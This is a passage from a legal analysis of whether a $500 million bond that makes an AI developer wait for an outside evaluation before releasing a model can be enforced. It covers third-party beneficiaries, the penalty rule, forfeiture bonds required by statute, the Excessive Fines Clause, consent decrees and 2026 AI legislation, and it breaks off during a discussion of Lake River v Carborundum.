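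Under section 1 of the 1999 Act, the charity can sue if the contract says that it may. It can also sue if the relevant term purports to benefit it, unless the contract shows that the parties did not intend it to have that right. The contract must identify the charity by name, class or description, but the charity need not exist yet, so the parties could name a compensation fund that somebody will set up later. Several other provisions affect the drafting:

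- The developer and the evaluator could agree to cancel the bond. They lose that power once the charity has told the developer that it accepts the benefit, or has relied on it in a way the developer knew about or should have foreseen. But a clause in the contract can preserve the power, so the charity should look for one.
- The developer can raise any relevant defence that it would have had against the evaluator. The charity therefore gains nothing on the penalty rule by suing as a third party.
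- The evaluator keeps its own right to enforce the promise. The Act protects the developer from paying twice only where the evaluator has recovered for the charity's loss, or for the expense of making good the breach. A fixed sum may be neither, so the contract should say that the developer owes $500 million once.

American law reaches a similar result by asking whether the charity is an intended beneficiary or only an incidental one. Under the Restatement, a third party can generally enforce a promise if doing so would carry out the parties' intentions and the person who obtained the promise meant the third party to benefit. A charity that merely wants models tested is an incidental beneficiary and cannot sue. A charity should qualify as an intended beneficiary if the contract names it as the recipient of the $500 million and states that it may enforce the payment, but the developer keeps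 its defences here too.

### Recovering for somebody else's loss

The charity might try to avoid the mismatch by claiming the public's losses as well as its own. English law normally limits a claimant to its own loss, but courts have developed an exception, mainly in building cases. In *Linden Gardens Trust v Lenesta Sludge Disposals* (1993), a company hired a builder and then transferred the site to a related company. The House of Lords allowed the first company to recover for defects that harmed the new owner, because the contracting parties could foresee that the building might pass to someone who had no contract with the builder.

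The House of Lords set limits on that exception in *Alfred McAlpine Construction v Panatown* (2000) (extracted at length in McKendrick's *Contract Law*). Panatown had hired McAlpine to build on land owned by another company in its group, an arrangement designed to save tax. The work was defective, but Panatown had lost nothing. Three of the five judges refused Panatown substantial damages, mainly because the landowner could sue McAlpine directly under a separate deed.

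This exception would not help the charity. If a release harms nobody, there is no loss for the charity to claim. The victims of a harmful release might be able to sue the developer for negligence, and Lord Jauncey saw no justification for letting one person recover another's loss when that other person has a remedy. The UK Supreme Court has since described the exception as limited, and in *Swynson v Lowick Rose* (2017) it rejected a claim because the transaction was not meant to benefit the person who bore the loss. A safety bond could at least meet that requirement by stating that it exists to protect the public.

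The judges in *Panatown* also debated a broader theory, that a claimant who does not get what it bargained for has itself suffered a loss. Lord Griffiths had suggested this in the *Linden Gardens* litigation, using the example of a husband who pays to repair the roof of a house his wife owns. Lord Goff added the example of a wealthy man who hires a builder to renovate the village hall. He thought it would be absurd to deny the man damages for bad work because someone else owns the hall. An earlier judge had awarded a landlord the cost of a wall that would benefit only his tenants, reasoning that a person may contract for what serves his interests, whether "commercial, aesthetic or merely eccentric".

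Lord Goff and Lord Millett, who accepted the broader theory in full, were in the minority. Lord Clyde objected that a breach of contract may cause a loss but is not itself a loss. He would allow a claim where someone arranges for money to go to a third party and then has to find it elsewhere, but only if that person intends to pay. According to Brick Court Chambers, a set of barristers, the Supreme Court in *Swynson* saw much to be said for the broader theory but did not need to decide the point.

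Even under the broader theory, the charity would recover very little. The theory measures the loss as the cost of getting the promised performance from someone else. In the example, the evaluator finished its report three weeks after the release, so the charity doesn't need to buy a replacement. The theory is more useful to the charity as evidence that a court can take an unselfish interest seriously. Lord Millett wrote that "the charitable donor has a legitimate interest in the object of his charity". He was dissenting, and he was discussing damages rather than penalties, but English judges now use almost the same words to test a bonded sum.

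### A charity and the public's interest

The judges in *ParkingEye* took the landowner's interest into account and described a scheme run for the shops, their customers and "the public at large". But Lords Neuberger and Sumption explained that the landowner had an interest in serving these groups because it received a fee from the parking company and rent from the shops. On a strict reading, the public's convenience mattered only because it was worth money to somebody in the arrangement. Lord Mance took a broader view, saying that a court should bear in mind "all the interests obviously involved".

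The charity should argue that public safety is its own interest, just as usable parking was the landowner's. Its trustees have a legal duty to pursue its purposes, and it has no shareholders whose profits could matter instead. The developer would answer that anyone could then justify an enormous sum by writing a mission statement. That objection is fair against a body set up to collect the bond, but much weaker against one that had been funding evaluations for years. An English court would probably accept the charity's argument if the contract recorded the purpose, though no judge in *Cavendish* had to go that far. A US court would probably reject it, for the reasons the city lost in *City of Rye*.

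A different argument is that the penalty rule does not apply at all when a third party gets the money. The UK Supreme Court described a typical penalty as a sum payable to "the other party", and the Australian definition requires a detriment to one party "to the benefit of the second party". If the developer makes its promise to the evaluator but pays a charity, neither description quite fits. Neither the UK Supreme Court in *Cavendish* nor the American judges in *Priebe* and *City of Rye* had to decide whether that matters, so these cases don't settle the question.

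The argument looks weak in England. The Supreme Court's test concerns the detriment the clause imposes on the party in breach, and the developer loses $500 million whoever receives it. If the payee's identity were decisive, any creditor could avoid the rule by having penalties paid to a third party of its choice.

Sending the money to a charity can ease a judge's suspicion that the person enforcing the promise wants a windfall. But it also makes the sum look less like compensation, since a party that expected a loss would normally want to keep the money. That could hurt an evaluator trying to defend the clause in an American court.

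The charity's main practical advantage is that it would want to enforce the bond. It has no business relationship with the developer to protect, and it would be embarrassed to let a breach pass. But it may not be able to afford years of litigation against a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars, and the prospect of $500 million could tempt it to pursue trivial breaches.

### Customers and cloud providers

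A business that builds its products on the developer's model can suffer a loss of its own. If the developer must withdraw an unsafe model, a bank that uses it may have to rebuild its systems, compensate its clients and pay for a replacement at short notice.

Suppose the bank expects a withdrawal to cost it $50 million, and thinks that releasing a model without a report makes a withdrawal 10 percentage points more likely. Its expected loss from an early release is then $5 million. An American court that judges the sum as it looked at signing could well enforce $5 million, even if the report turns out to be clean. A hundred such customers with separate contracts could put $500 million at stake, and each would be defending a sum that matched its own expected loss. The developer would probably reply that a customer can protect itself by staying on the old model until the report arrives. The customers'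 case is stronger if the developer replaces models automatically and doesn't let them stay on the old one.

Most customers would not be eager to sue. They want the new model, they depend on the developer, and a discount on next year's bill may be worth more to them than a lawsuit. The developer could settle with them one at a time.

A cloud provider, which rents computing power to the developer, might cite the cost of responding if a dangerous model ran on its machines, or the damage to its reputation. It is also well placed to notice and stop an early release. But it earns money whenever the model runs, and the big cloud companies have invested heavily in the developers they supply. A bond payable to a part-owner of the developer would deter little if everyone expected the owner to waive it.

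### Insurers and investors

A liability insurer has a clearer reason to object, because it pays if the model hurts people. Its business is estimating risk, so it can produce the calculation that a charity lacks. If its policy covers up to $200 million, and an early release adds 5 percentage points to the chance of a full payout, its expected loss rises by $10 million. That calculation limits the bond, because an insurer that could not lose much more than $200 million could hardly defend $500 million as an estimate of its loss. The developer would also argue that the insurer could have charged a higher premium, or refused to cover models released without a report. If it had refused, it would have little to lose from the breach.

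Investors are a worse choice. An investor that owns 10 percent of the developer and collects $500 million from it loses about $50 million through its own shares. The other owners bear the remaining $450 million, so the bond mostly moves money among shareholders. The investor also shares in any profits from an early release.

English law gives some support for paying the money to an investor. In *Cavendish*, Lord Mance accepted that during the first 18 months the buyer, as a shareholder, could not have claimed damages of its own for harm to the company. He still upheld the clause because the buyer had a proper interest in the value of its shares. An investor that invested in reliance on the developer's safety promises could make a similar argument, although the buyer in *Cavendish* was adjusting a price and the investor would be collecting a payment.

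### Rivals bound by the same rule

Suppose the developer and three rivals sign one agreement. Each promises not to release a model above the threshold before an outside evaluator has reported on it, and a company that breaks the promise pays $500 million, divided among the other three. Their promises to one another are consideration, so the agreement doesn't need to be a deed.

Unlike the charity, the rivals lose money, because the developer's three-week head start takes customers from companies that are keeping their own promises to wait. Nobody can say exactly how many customers they lose, and American courts are most willing to accept an agreed sum when the loss is hard to measure. The rivals lose those customers even if the report finds that the model was safe, so they could win even in a court that looks at what happened after the breach.

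The amount is still a problem. If the parties expected the head start to earn the developer $300 million, with $200 million of that coming out of the rivals' profits, the $500 million bond is two and a half times the rivals' expected loss. An American judge might enforce a bond of $200 million but reject one of $500 million, and the rivals would then have to prove their actual losses.

An English judge could also consider the other companies' interest in maintaining the common standard, since one unpunished early release could lead them to stop waiting too. This resembles Dunlop's interest in protecting its distribution system from undercutting.

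The analogy is imperfect. Dunlop owned the brand and had built the system it was protecting, whereas the rivals share a rule that costs all of them money, and each might secretly prefer to be free of it. But each wants to avoid being the only one waiting. That is a genuine commercial interest, and probably enough for an English court, including a judge who followed Lord Mance in looking for a "business interest".

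The rivals would want to enforce against a company that got ahead of them. They might be too keen, and argue that a competitor's model was above the threshold when it wasn't. But if all four companies wanted to release early, they could agree to drop the rule. A drafter could guard against this by giving a charity its own right to enforce the promise to wait. Under the 1999 Act, once the charity had accepted that right, the companies could not cancel it without the charity's consent unless the contract let them.

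### The competition-law risk

An agreement among competitors to delay their products could be illegal, as Dunlop's resale-price clause would be today. The Sherman Act in the US prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and UK and EU law prohibit agreements that restrict competition unless they qualify for an exemption. A developer sued for $500 million would argue that the agreement was illegal and therefore unenforceable. The competitors might also be fined, or sued by customers who had to wait for better models.

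A safety purpose may not protect the AI companies from antitrust liability. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the society defended a rule that stopped engineers from competing on price by arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous work. The US Supreme Court rejected this defence because the Sherman Act does not let competitors argue that competition itself is harmful. The AI companies could reply that they still compete on price and quality, and that a short independent test is more like an ordinary product standard, which courts treat more leniently. Their position would be stronger if an outside body set the threshold, the evaluator had a short deadline, and the companies did not tell one another their launch dates.

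This risk partly undermines the rivals' advantage under the penalty rule. To defend the sum, the rivals would have to show how much business they lose when a competitor releases sooner, and a competition regulator could use the same figures to show how much competition the agreement suppresses. The companies could reduce the risk by each making a separate promise to an independent charity and paying the bonded sum to it. A regulator might still find an agreement among them if they had coordinated those promises. In an American court, the charity would also again have no loss to compare with the $500 million.

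## When a statute requires the bond or a government holds it

The charity would probably collect nothing in an American court because it has no financial loss of its own. A state agency would have no loss either, but American courts have long let governments keep the full sum of a bond that a statute required. The legislature has decided how much a violator should pay, and judges are much less willing to second-guess that decision than the terms of a private agreement.

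Courts distinguish forfeiture bonds from indemnity bonds. Under a forfeiture bond, a party that breaks the condition owes the whole sum, without proof of loss. An indemnity bond covers only the loss or liabilities the breach caused, up to the bonded sum. A developer that released its model three weeks early would owe $500 million under a forfeiture bond, but perhaps only a fine and the agency's costs under an indemnity bond. The two documents can look almost identical, so judges read them alongside the underlying statute and regulations.

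Holding the bond does not by itself exempt a government from the penalty rule. The federal government lost in *Priebe*, and the city lost in *City of Rye*, where no statute authorized its bond.

### Clark v. Barnard: the unfinished railway

In 1869 Rhode Island passed an act letting the Boston, Hartford & Erie Railroad extend its line from Providence towards Massachusetts. The act would take effect only if the company deposited a $100,000 bond promising to finish the extension before 1 January 1872. The company gave the bond and, in place of guarantors, a certificate for $100,000 of City of Boston debt. It went bankrupt in October 1870 without building any of the extension, and the people managing its bankruptcy sued to get the money back. Both sides accepted that the evidence showed no loss to the state or its residents.

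The trial court returned the money, reasoning that a bond secures only actual damages. In *Clark v. Barnard* (1883) the U.S. Supreme Court reversed and gave Rhode Island the full $100,000 with interest. Justice Matthews reasoned that the state, as a government, had no financial stake in the railway, so the parties can't have meant the bond to cover the state's own losses. If the legislature was thinking of the public's trade, that harm couldn't be calculated, and the state "had established its own measure of the public loss". He added that demanding a bond only to return it after a breach would have been "a vain and senseless thing".

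Matthews also held that the sum was a statutory penalty for failing to perform a statutory duty. A court can use equity to relieve someone of a harsh bargain, but not of a harsh law. He quoted Lord Macclesfield, the judge in *Peachy*: "You can never say the law has determined hardly". Three years later, in *Bignall v. Gould*, the same court allowed the holder of a private $10,000 bond to recover only one cent.

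The charity's claim fails because it cannot count the damage that an unsafe model might do to strangers. *Clark* helps a government avoid this problem. A legislature represents those strangers, and it can set the amount forfeited for an early release without showing that the state itself expected a loss.

### Schull: the restored oil well

Illinois required anyone drilling an oil well to give the state a bond, $1,000 for a single well, to ensure they obeyed the Oil and Gas Act and restored the land afterwards. Some drillers left a site unrestored, and in 1953 the state sued the insurer that had guaranteed their bond. The insurer then paid to have the site restored, and the state's mining department was satisfied with the work. In *People ex rel. Schull v. Massachusetts Bonding* (1954), the Illinois Supreme Court still made the insurer pay the full $1,000, plus interest and costs.

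The judges started by presuming, in the government's favor, that a bond given to a public body to obey the law in return for a permit is a forfeiture bond unless the statute, the regulations or the bond itself shows otherwise. They could hardly imagine how an unrestored well would cost the state money unless the state owned land nearby, so a bond limited to the state's own loss would be an empty formality.

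The insurer also argued that the legislature had already valued the harm by capping the criminal fine for a first offence at $100. The judges disagreed, so the state collected $1,000, ten times the maximum fine.

*Schull* is weaker authority on late repairs than it first appears, because the insurer did not separately argue that fixing the site should reduce the debt. The insurer cited the restoration to show that the bond covered only losses.

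### Zerbey: the liquor permit

During Prohibition, Zerbey got a federal permit to sell alcohol for purposes other than drinking. He gave the government a $100,000 bond, promising to follow the liquor laws. The government later claimed the whole $100,000, alleging that he had failed to keep records and had sold spirits for drinking. It did not allege any loss. In *United States v. Zerbey* (1926), the U.S. Supreme Court held that the bond covered only the taxes, interest, penalties and other liabilities that resulted from the breach.

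Like the Illinois drillers, Zerbey had promised a public body that he would obey the law in return for a permit. But Congress had left the sum to the Commissioner of Internal Revenue, who could require a bond "in such form and amount as he may prescribe". The Commissioner had issued two forms, one for applicants with a guarantor, like Zerbey, and one for applicants who deposited government bonds as collateral. Under the collateral form, the government would sell the bonds after a breach, take what the applicant owed and return the rest. Justice Sanford reasoned that the Commissioner could not have meant applicants with a guarantor to owe more than applicants with collateral.

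Sanford also thought it clear that the Commissioner had not meant to take $100,000 for every breach, even one as slight as failing to record a sale. He left open whether Congress could have authorized the Commissioner to prescribe a penalty.

### One bond can do both

A bond can cover losses under some of its conditions and be forfeited in full under others. In the Fourth Circuit's *Eagle Indemnity Co. v. United States* (1927), a Cuban schooner carrying nearly 9,000 cases of spirits and alcohol arrived in distress at Norfolk, Virginia. Its papers listed its destination as St. Pierre, a French island off Canada. Customs officials took a $10,000 bond before letting it leave. The ship's master promised to pay port charges, cover certain losses, land the cargo in St. Pierre, and send proof of the landing. The proof never arrived, and two months later the Coast Guard found the schooner anchored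 off Maine with canvas over its name.

The federal appeals court held that the promises about charges and losses only indemnified the government, but the promise about the cargo carried a forfeiture. The insurer owed the full $10,000, although the government never showed where the liquor had gone. The judges noted that only the master and crew would know where it went, and that the government could not follow the ship. A bond that required proof of a particular loss would have been almost useless to the government.

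An AI regulator might be in a similar position, since it relies heavily on the developer to tell it which models are running and who is using them. It would do better with a condition it can check from its own files, such as whether it received an evaluator's report before the release.

### What a forfeiture bond needs

These cases suggest four requirements:

1. A legislature has authorized the bond. An agency's general wish to protect the public is not enough, as the city learned in *City of Rye*.
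2. The statute fixes the sum, or clearly lets an agency fix it. A formula can work too. The Fourth Circuit relied on an earlier Supreme Court case about a customs bond for double the value of any package that an importer failed to return.
3. The condition is to obey the law. The developer should have a duty under a statute or regulation to wait for the report, and not only under the bond.
4. The documents clearly provide for forfeiture. The statute, the regulations and the bond form should all make the developer lose the entire sum without proof of loss, and none of them should mention returning a surplus.

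A government may be able to win without meeting all four. The customs officials in *Eagle Indemnity* apparently chose the $10,000 themselves, and their form did not spell out that it was a forfeiture bond. But a drafter with $500 million at stake should not rely on a judge to fill the gaps.

Suppose a state forbids developers from releasing a model above the threshold until they file an outside evaluator's report with a state agency. A developer must post a $500 million bond before training such a model, and it forfeits the whole sum to the state if it releases the model without filing the report. The developer in the running example releases its model three weeks early, and the report turns out to be clean.

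The state should defeat any objection based on the penalty rule. Rhode Island kept the bond money although nobody had lost anything, so the clean report should not help the developer. The late filing probably wouldn't help either, because the legislature wanted to prevent a release before anyone had examined the model.

The state's position would be much weaker if the legislature had told the agency only to obtain "adequate security" and the agency had copied a standard surety form. The developer could then rely on *Zerbey* and offer to pay whatever fine the law set for an early release. It would have a similar argument if the bond also covered quarterly paperwork, since a judge might doubt that anyone meant to take $500 million for a late filing. The agency could address that problem by setting a separate, smaller sum for paperwork.

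The legislature could even name the charity as the recipient. In *Priebe*, Justice Frankfurter objected to private parties collecting penalties without a legislature's permission, and a statute would give that permission.

### The Excessive Fines Clause

A bond that satisfies *Clark* may still be unconstitutional. The Eighth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids "excessive fines", and the Supreme Court applies that ban to forfeitures that are at least partly punishment.

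In *United States v. Bajakajian* (1998), a man tried to fly out of Los Angeles with $357,144 in cash without filing the report that federal law required for amounts over $10,000. He had obtained the money lawfully and was taking it abroad to repay a debt. The government tried to take all of it, but five of the nine justices held that this would be "grossly disproportional" to the offence. The maximum fine under the federal sentencing guidelines was $5,000, so the forfeiture was about 71 times as large. The offence had done little harm, because it would only have deprived the government of a piece of information.

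The Supreme Court extended the clause to the states in *Timbs v. Indiana* (2019). Indiana had seized a $42,000 Land Rover from a man who sold a small amount of heroin, an offence with a maximum fine of $10,000. The justices did not decide whether the seizure was excessive, but Indiana's courts later held that it was.

The developer would compare itself to Bajakajian, since it too failed to give the government information on time and hurt nobody. The state would answer that its rule exists because an unexamined model might kill people, and that the *Bajakajian* majority left judgments about punishment to the legislature in the first instance. This would be less convincing if the same statute set a maximum fine of $1 million for an early release. The bond would then be 500 times the fine, and the legislature would seem to have judged the seriousness of the offence inconsistently. A careful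 legislature would set the fine and the bond together and record why it chose such large sums.

#### Does it matter that the developer agreed?

The Supreme Court has not decided whether the clause covers a bond that a company agreed to post. The state would argue that the developer chose to train the model and signed the bond, so the $500 million is a debt rather than a fine.

But to escape the penalty rule, the state needs the opposite argument, that the sum is a punishment. In *Clark*, Matthews relied on an earlier ruling by Chief Justice Taney about a bond for a ship's registration papers. Taney had called the sum "a fixed and certain punishment for an offense", and thought it no less a punishment because the government had taken security in advance. If the state calls the $500 million a punishment to avoid proving a loss, it is hard to see how it can deny that when the developer invokes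 the Eighth Amendment.

Consent also means little if a company can't operate without signing. So a court would probably apply the clause to a bond the law requires of every developer. The state would have a better argument if the developer had volunteered a larger bond than the law required, perhaps in return for a faster review.

A charity enforcing a private contract, as in the original example, has to overcome the penalty rule but probably not the Eighth Amendment's Excessive Fines Clause. In *Browning-Ferris v. Kelco Disposal* (1989), the Supreme Court held that the clause does not limit punitive damages in a lawsuit between private parties when the government neither brings the case nor shares in the award. The Court left open whether the clause protects companies at all, but Colorado's highest court has since held that it does.

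### Penalties agreed in a consent decree

A regulator can also obtain an agreed penalty by settling a lawsuit. In a consent decree, the two sides write the terms and a judge enters them as a court order. Many environmental decrees include "stipulated penalties", often a fixed sum for each day a company is late in meeting a deadline. These are probably the closest equivalent to a safety bond negotiated between a company and a regulator, although the company usually pays after the breach instead of depositing money beforehand.

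*United States v. Krilich* (1996), decided by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois, concerned Robert Krilich, a landowner accused of illegally filling wetlands near Chicago. He had agreed to finish a new wetland of about three acres by May 1993 or pay $2,500 for each day he was late. He missed his deadlines by at least 523 days, which came to $1,307,500. He argued that this was an unenforceable penalty because the delay had saved him only $11,900.

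Judge Hart called this "an odd argument". The parties had been compromising over Clean Water Act fines of up to $25,000 a day, not estimating damages, and the agreed rate was a tenth of that maximum. Hart therefore did not have to decide whether an excessive agreed penalty would be unenforceable. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Krilich v. United States*, the appeals court broadly upheld his decision in 1997 but sent the case back for him to correct an error in calculating the sum.

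The Seventh Circuit was less tentative about excessive penalties in *United States of America v. Shakeab Alshabkhoun and A&A Farms* (2002), where it accepted that a court can refuse to enforce an unreasonable penalty in a decree. A Wisconsin farm had dug a drainage ditch through wetlands, agreed to restore them, and finished late. The court still upheld an award of about $508,000, including legal fees, partly because the penalties were less than 10 percent of what the statute allowed.

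The farm also complained that the penalties had kept growing while it disputed them, citing *United States v. Witco*, a Delaware case in which a judge had refused to enforce such penalties. The Seventh Circuit replied that Witco had already finished its cleanup and had a good-faith argument based on a change in the law, whereas the farm had left the work undone and had no legitimate ground for its dispute. If a safety bond charges by the day, the drafter should consider pausing the charges during a good-faith dispute, such as one over whether a model is above the threshold, provided the developer withdraws the model in the meantime.

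#### Judges can adjust a decree

Judges seem to have more flexibility with a decree than with a contract, where they generally enforce a penalty clause in full or not at all. In *United States v. Rueth Development Co* (2002), in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Indiana, a property company owed $4,018,500 for missing deadlines to restore wetlands. That included $122,500 for paying a $23,500 fine 67 days late. But the judge gave the company four extra months on several tasks because the deadlines had passed before the court approved the decree. He also stopped counting days of delay once the company had done 95 percent of the digging.

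The D.C. Circuit's *United States of America v. Volvo Powertrain Corporation* (2014) went further in the government's favor. To settle claims that they had cheated on emissions tests, several engine makers had agreed to meet a new pollution standard a year early. A Volvo company then sought certificates for 8,354 engines that did not meet it. The stipulated-penalty clause was so badly drafted that, read literally, it could never apply to engines of this type. The trial judge still used the clause's formula as a guide and ordered Volvo Powertrain to pay about $72 million.

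The appeals court upheld the award without a finding on how much harm the engines had done. A judge enforcing a decree may base the sum on "losses, gains, or some other measure the court finds appropriate". In this case the measure was fairness to the other manufacturers, because Caterpillar had already paid penalties under a similar formula. Caterpillar had also reported Volvo's engines to the government. A regulator that settled with several AI developers on the same terms could likewise expect them to watch one another.

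But a judge's approval does not by itself make a penalty enforceable. In *Checkers Eight v. Hawkins, La-Van*, a court noted that parts of court-approved settlements can be unenforceable penalties under Illinois law. The penalties in *Krilich* were easy to defend because a statute already exposed the landowner to much larger fines.

That is the main obstacle to this route for a $500 million safety bond. California could sue a developer for breaking its published safety framework, and the developer could settle by promising to wait for outside evaluations. But an agreed penalty at a tenth of the state's maximum fine would be only $100,000. Neither *Krilich* nor the farm's case would support a $500 million penalty, which is 500 times the maximum.

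### No AI law appears to require a bond

As of December 2026, no AI law in force appears to require a safety bond, and neither do the main bills in Congress. California, New York and Illinois have enacted laws on advanced AI that cover transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

The framework duty in California's SB 53 applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, which can largely choose what their frameworks contain, according to an analysis for the California State Assembly. SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both cap the fine for a first violation at $1 million, but the RAISE Act allows up to $3 million for each later one. The RAISE Act requires large developers to publish and follow their frameworks from 1 January 2027, according to PRIA's bill-tracking page, *New York S 8828*.

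The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would require large developers to follow a published framework and pay for an annual independent audit. *Congress moves at tech pace*, an analysis from the Canary Institute's website, describes a new power for the Secretary of Commerce to suspend a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk. A developer that defied a suspension order could owe $10 million per violation per day.

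| Law or bill | Status | Maximum fine | What it would take to reach $500 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | In force | $1 million per violation | 500 violations |
| New York RAISE Act | Enacted | $1 million, then $3 million per violation | About 167 violations |
| FRONTIER Act | Introduced in July 2026 | $10 million per violation per day, for defying an emergency order | 50 days |

Only the federal fine is close to the size of the bond. A developer that disobeyed an emergency order for three weeks would owe $210 million. But the developer in the running example faces no such order.

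AI law may lack bonds partly because it rarely requires permits. The oil driller, the liquor seller and the ship's master all needed official permission, and the government could demand a bond before giving it. Developers generally don't need permission to release a model. That could change if Congress adopts the Senate draft described in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). An agency that can block a release could easily require a bond first, if the statute allows it.

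State legislatures may have less room to act. The Senate draft would override state AI laws, and the FRONTIER Act would displace state rules on transparency, outside audits and incident reports. A state bond requirement that depends on an outside evaluation could easily count as an audit rule. The politics are also difficult. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, which covers bills through June 2026, finds that the strictest state proposals have stalled, while modest ones close to existing industry practice have become law.

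### The White House accord

The six companies that signed safety commitments at the White House in September 2026 did so voluntarily. A federal official might still suggest that each company back its commitments with a bond, and argue that the government could keep the money as Rhode Island did.

That argument would fail without further legislation. Congress did not enact the accord, so a company that breaks it breaks a promise but does not by that act alone break the law. The President can't create a statutory duty by signing an agreement, and an executive order can't create one either unless Congress has delegated the power. The parties could write clear words of forfeiture into the bond, but those words would not have the authority of a statute.

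A court would probably treat such a bond as an ordinary contract with the government and could find it an unenforceable penalty, as the Supreme Court found a damages clause in the dried-egg contract in *Priebe*. The commitments would be more useful as a draft for Congress, which could turn them into legal duties and set a bond for each. A regulator could also write them into a consent decree, but only if it had a legal claim against the company to settle.

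## Setting an amount that deters and survives

Without a statute that sets the amount, the parties have to choose it and later defend it in court. They can start either from what the developer would gain by breaking its promise or from the harm a breach might cause. These calculations use different facts, and one can easily produce a sum a hundred times larger than the other.

### What it takes to deter

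Let G be what an early release is worth to the developer, F the sum it would forfeit, and p the probability that someone detects the breach and collects the money. A developer that cares only about expected profit will wait if pF is at least G. If G is $200 million and p is 0.5, F must be at least $400 million.

The $500 million bond narrowly passes this test, because the developer would expect to lose $250 million and gain $200 million by releasing early. The bond would stop deterring if p fell below 0.4, or if a rival's launch pushed the value of an early release above $250 million.

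In the running example everyone can see the release, so p is mostly the chance that a court enforces the bond. For a breach inside the company, such as training past an agreed limit, detection may be the bigger problem. A charity can reasonably tell a judge that the sum has to exceed the gain because some breaches go unnoticed, but it can hardly justify doubling the sum because the judge might refuse to enforce the bond.

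A larger sum also makes enforcement less likely. Suppose the charity had a 60 percent chance of collecting $400 million in an English court, but only a 20 percent chance of collecting $1 billion. The developer's expected loss would be $240 million with the smaller bond and $200 million with the larger one, so the larger bond would deter less. If the charity's chance were 5 percent, the bond would have to be $4 billion to produce an expected loss of $200 million, and few judges would enforce a bond that large.

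### What an early release might cost the public

The expected public harm is the added probability of a disaster multiplied by its cost. For a disaster costing $100 billion, the results are:

| Added probability | Expected public harm | $500 million compared with that harm |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | $10 million | 50 times as much |
| 1 in 1,000 | $100 million | 5 times as much |
| 1 in 200 | $500 million | The same |
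| 1 in 100 | $1 billion | Half as much |

Only the probability of disaster added by skipping the evaluation counts. Suppose there is a 1 in 100 chance that the model has a dangerous flaw, a 1 in 2 chance that the evaluator would catch it, and a 1 in 50 chance that the flaw causes a disaster during the three weeks before the report. Skipping the evaluation then adds a 1 in 10,000 chance of disaster, or $10 million in expected loss. If the flaw were certain to cause a disaster in that time, the added chance would be 1 in 200, just enough for the expected loss to match the bond.

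Nobody has good data for any of these numbers. Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, suggests a way to estimate them, though for a government insurance program rather than a bond. The program would charge developers a fee for each large training run. A government agency would assign a cost to each disaster scenario and survey independent experts and developers for the probabilities. The program would pay respondents using the Bayesian Truth Serum, which rewards answers that prove more common than respondents predicted. Developers would still have a reason to understate the risk, so the program could ignore a developer's own answers when setting that developer's fee.

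The developer and the charity could commission a smaller survey before choosing the bonded sum. They would need to ask how much releasing the model without a report adds to the risk, not how dangerous the model is overall. Trout acknowledges that the payment system needs more testing, and honest experts might still disagree by a factor of 100. But a judge would probably trust a survey's median more than a number picked by the charity's director.

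### Which calculation helps in which court

Neither calculation measures the charity's own loss as beneficiary. Its expected loss may be zero whether the developer stands to gain $200 million or $2 billion, and whether the expected harm to the public is $10 million or $1 billion.

| Legal test | Deterrence figure of $400 million | Estimate of public harm |
|---|---|---|
| US, ordinary agreed damages | Hurts, as evidence that the sum was meant to compel performance | Irrelevant if only the charity's loss counts. If the judge counts public harm, $1 billion supports the bond and $10 million undermines it |
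| US, bond rule | No help | No help, because the charity can recover only the loss the breach caused |
| England | Helps, because the bond is only 1.25 times the sum needed to deter | $1 billion helps a lot. At $10 million, the charity has to rely mainly on deterrence |
| Australia | May help | A wide range is safer than a precise figure |

The English row assumes that the charity may rely on the public's safety as its own interest. If so, the charity's lack of a personal loss does not by itself defeat its claim, as the buyer's success in *Cavendish* showed.

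Australia's highest court also accepts that a contract may protect non-financial interests (Worthington, 2016, *The Death of Penalties in Two Legal Cultures?*). The charity's best argument there is that nobody can put a money value on the harm, but a memorandum valuing it at exactly $500 million would contradict that.

A memo explaining that nothing less than $400 million would make the developer wait is therefore good evidence that the bond amount is proportionate under English law, but an American judge may read it as an admission that the amount is a penalty.

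### The record to make at signing

Many courts judge the sum by what the parties knew when they signed, so a justification written after the breach is of limited use. In California, most commercial clauses are valid unless the challenger shows that they were unreasonable "under the circumstances existing at the time the contract was made", a statutory test quoted in National Law Review's *California And Liquidated Damage Clauses*. For a safety bond, the record should cover the following:

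- The harm estimate and its method. The parties should keep the inputs, the range of answers, the names of the experts and the date. Akin Gump advises including projected attorneys' fees and collection costs. These would at least give the charity some expected loss of its own, though perhaps $5 million rather than $500 million.
- The beneficiary's interest. Recitals should state facts, such as how long the charity has funded evaluations and what it hopes this one will find. Simply declaring the sum reasonable does little good. Judges in California and New York gave such declarations almost no weight, according to Aline's *Liquidated damages clause* (2026), a guide from a contract-software company.
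- Legal advice on both sides. Each party should have its own lawyers and keep the drafts. If the charity first asked for $800 million and the developer bargained it down, that is useful evidence. After studying more than fifty recent decisions from each state, Marquard (2021), in *An Empirical Study of the Enforcement of Liquidated Damages Clauses*, found that courts in California and New York are more likely to enforce clauses between sophisticated parties.
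- Regulatory fines. The record should explain why the parties thought California's $1 million maximum for one violation too small. A developer that gained $200 million from an early release could pay it 200 times over before losing money.

The contract also needs to state whether the $500 million replaces any claim for damages. Aline describes a clause in a commercial lease that failed because the landlord could collect both the agreed sum and its actual damages for the same breach. Another California clause, which set a minimum of $10,000 per breach, failed because it was too vague.

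Keeping a record is risky if the parties chose the sum before estimating the loss. The developer's lawyers will probably obtain the charity's working papers, and a charity that commissioned five estimates and kept the highest would look worse than one that commissioned none. If an honest estimate produces a lower figure, such as $10 million, the parties should either reduce the sum or be ready to defend it on deterrence alone.

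### One sum for trivial and grave breaches

A flat sum is open to challenge because a minor breach and a grave one would not plausibly cause the same loss. Even a sum that shrinks over the course of the contract can fail if it shrinks too slowly, as Posner (1985) held for a federal appeals court in *Lake River Corp. v. Carborundum*.

Carborundum made an abrasive powder used in steelmaking and hired Lake River to bag and distribute it. Lake River had to buy an $89,000 bagging system, so it insisted that Carborundum guarantee to ship at least 22,500 tons over three years, for about $533,000 in fees, and pay the full price for any shortfall. Demand for steel then collapsed. Carborundum shipped only 12,000 tons, and Lake River claimed the remaining $241,000.

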